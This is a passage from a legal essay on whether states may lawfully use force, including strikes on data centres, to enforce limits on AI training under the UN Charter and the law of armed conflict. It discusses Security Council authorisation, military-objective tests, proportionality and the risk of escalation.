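The UN Security Council is the legal route that best fits a future danger. It can authorise force once it finds a threat to the peace, without waiting for an armed attack, and its decisions bind states that have joined no AI treaty. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If the United States and China led the coalition, they would still need the other three to vote in favour or abstain. Because each of the five could veto a strike on itself, the Council could not authorise one against the United States or China, the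 countries most able to train a dangerous model.

The draft doesn't require the Council's approval, and a training run that reaches the ceiling in 28 hours would leave the Council little time for debate. The Council could adopt limits and a procedure in advance, but its members would then have to agree on the numbers before any emergency.

### Whether the building is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, divides objects into military objectives and civilian objects, and forbids attacks on civilian objects. A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Purpose" here means intended future use.

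Klonowska and Schmitt think the first part is fairly easy to meet. A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs AI for planning operations would meet it, but not one that only stores park rangers' personnel records. The second part depends more on the situation, because a merely possible or speculative advantage does not count. Bank Sepah seems to fall between their examples, since an army needs to pay its soldiers but payroll is only indirectly connected to the fighting.

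An attacker has to determine whether a building is civilian or military before striking it. The prevailing view is that an object should be treated as civilian in case of doubt, and the American military's manual tells commanders to make that presumption. If Iran's purpose in bombing the Amazon sites was to find out what they were used for, the strikes were unlawful. It is unknown whether any military used the sites. The American armed forces use AWS, but their rules generally require data to be stored in the United States or on military premises. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, finds nothing in the public record to establish that the strikes were lawful.

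The amount of doubt the law allows an attacker depends partly on the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm if the attacker is wrong. This resembles the earlier rule for deciding how certain a government should be, under which a large enough danger could justify striking a site that was almost certainly innocent. The law would not permit such a strike, because it starts by presuming that the site is civilian. The attacker must also do everything feasible to check. A short breakout time reduces what is feasible, but any remaining doubt does not count as evidence against the site.

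Klonowska and Schmitt write that a data centre does not become a target just because it trained an AI that was later used in a conflict. The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, about an Amazon site in Indiana that helped build Anthropic's Claude, which American forces reportedly used against Iran. He said that past training did not settle whether the site could be targeted, but that it could become targetable if it was now training the model for use in military operations, for instance by improving how the model classifies objects.

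If a government bombed a site training a forbidden model in a country it was not at war with, the attack itself would start an armed conflict, as Iran's bombardment did with the UAE and Bahrain, so the targeting rules would apply. The attacker would have to show that the site contributed to military action. A commercial laboratory might be a year from releasing its model and have no military customer. On Klonowska and Schmitt's reading, its "purpose" would make it a target only if its future use were almost certain to be military.

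Preventing an AI from escaping human control would be an enormous benefit, but it is hard to call it a military advantage over an enemy. The test may therefore protect a data centre used for a private project that could endanger everyone, even though a data centre running a small system that helps an army choose targets may be a lawful target in wartime.

| What the site is doing | Basis for using force | Lawful target? |
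|---|---|---|
| Training a commercial model above the limit, in a member state | Consent, if the treaty clearly gives it, or the Security Council | Probably not |
| Doing the same in a non-member state | The Security Council | Probably not |
| Preparing a military AI for an attack about to begin | Self-defence, if the attack is imminent | Probably |
| Updating a model that an enemy is using in a current war | Depends on who is lawfully defending itself | Possibly |
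| Nothing military now, though it trained such a model last year | As above | No |

None of the entries depends on a FLOP count, so even if a treaty defined a violation precisely, its members might still have no lawful target.

*Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) argues that the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict regulate peacetime military preparations poorly, especially those involving disruptive technology, and calls for a body of rules to govern them. Those rules would be a sensible place for limits on AI training. The current lack of such rules doesn't entitle any state to bomb another's laboratory.

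### When soldiers and civilians share the computers

If an army uses part of a commercial data centre, and attacking it would bring a definite advantage, the prevailing view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. The attack must still be proportionate, meaning the expected harm to civilians and civilian property must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

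Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must weigh damage to the civilian part of a building that also has a military use. Klonowska and Schmitt attribute to the United States and Israel the view that it need not, at least when a bomb could not destroy one part without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that it must. In the earlier example from Abilene, one per cent of the chips ran a prohibited project while the rest served customers. If that project was military and occupied part of one of the eight buildings, the view attributed to the United States would let an attacker ignore the customers' servers in the same building. Under the ICRC's view, the attacker would have to weigh the loss of those servers and consider whether a cyber operation could disable the project instead.

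Much of the disruption seen in the Gulf might not count on either view. Klonowska and Schmitt report a consensus that inconvenience alone does not count. Trouble accessing a bank account would count only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger, though it is unsettled whether the loss of a system's function can count by itself. If a medical service failed and patients were endangered, that would count if the attacker could have foreseen it. Such harm is hard to foresee because outsiders seldom know which services a data centre hosts. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even cloud providers may not know.

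UNIDIR maintains that an attacker must assess the military advantage of destroying a site without regard to backups elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that backups don't remove the advantage, but say they reduce it, so less civilian harm would be acceptable. I think their approach is more sensible for a training run spread over 20 sites, each with a full copy of the model, because destroying one site might achieve little and could still hurt many customers.

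The engineers inside a data centre are civilians, and UNIDIR notes that they lose their protection only if they participate directly in hostilities. Someone debugging a commercial training run in peacetime is clearly not doing that, so the engineers' likely deaths would have to be weighed against the strike.

A strike on a data centre can widen a conflict because of where the site is or who owns it. UNIDIR warns that a country's military may rely on computing in a neutral state, which would tempt an enemy to attack there. CSIS, an American think tank, wants Washington to declare that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States, without specifying exactly which companies. Under such a policy, a country that struck an American-owned data centre in the Gulf to enforce a training limit could end up at war with both the host country and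 the United States.

States already have a duty to keep military work apart from civilians where feasible. South Korea has a separate data centre for defence, and Buzatu urges other governments to separate or strictly compartmentalise their military AI. A treaty could similarly confine large training runs to buildings that host no public services, which would reduce the civilian harm from a strike. However, companies could no longer switch chips between training and serving customers, and enemies could identify these buildings more easily.
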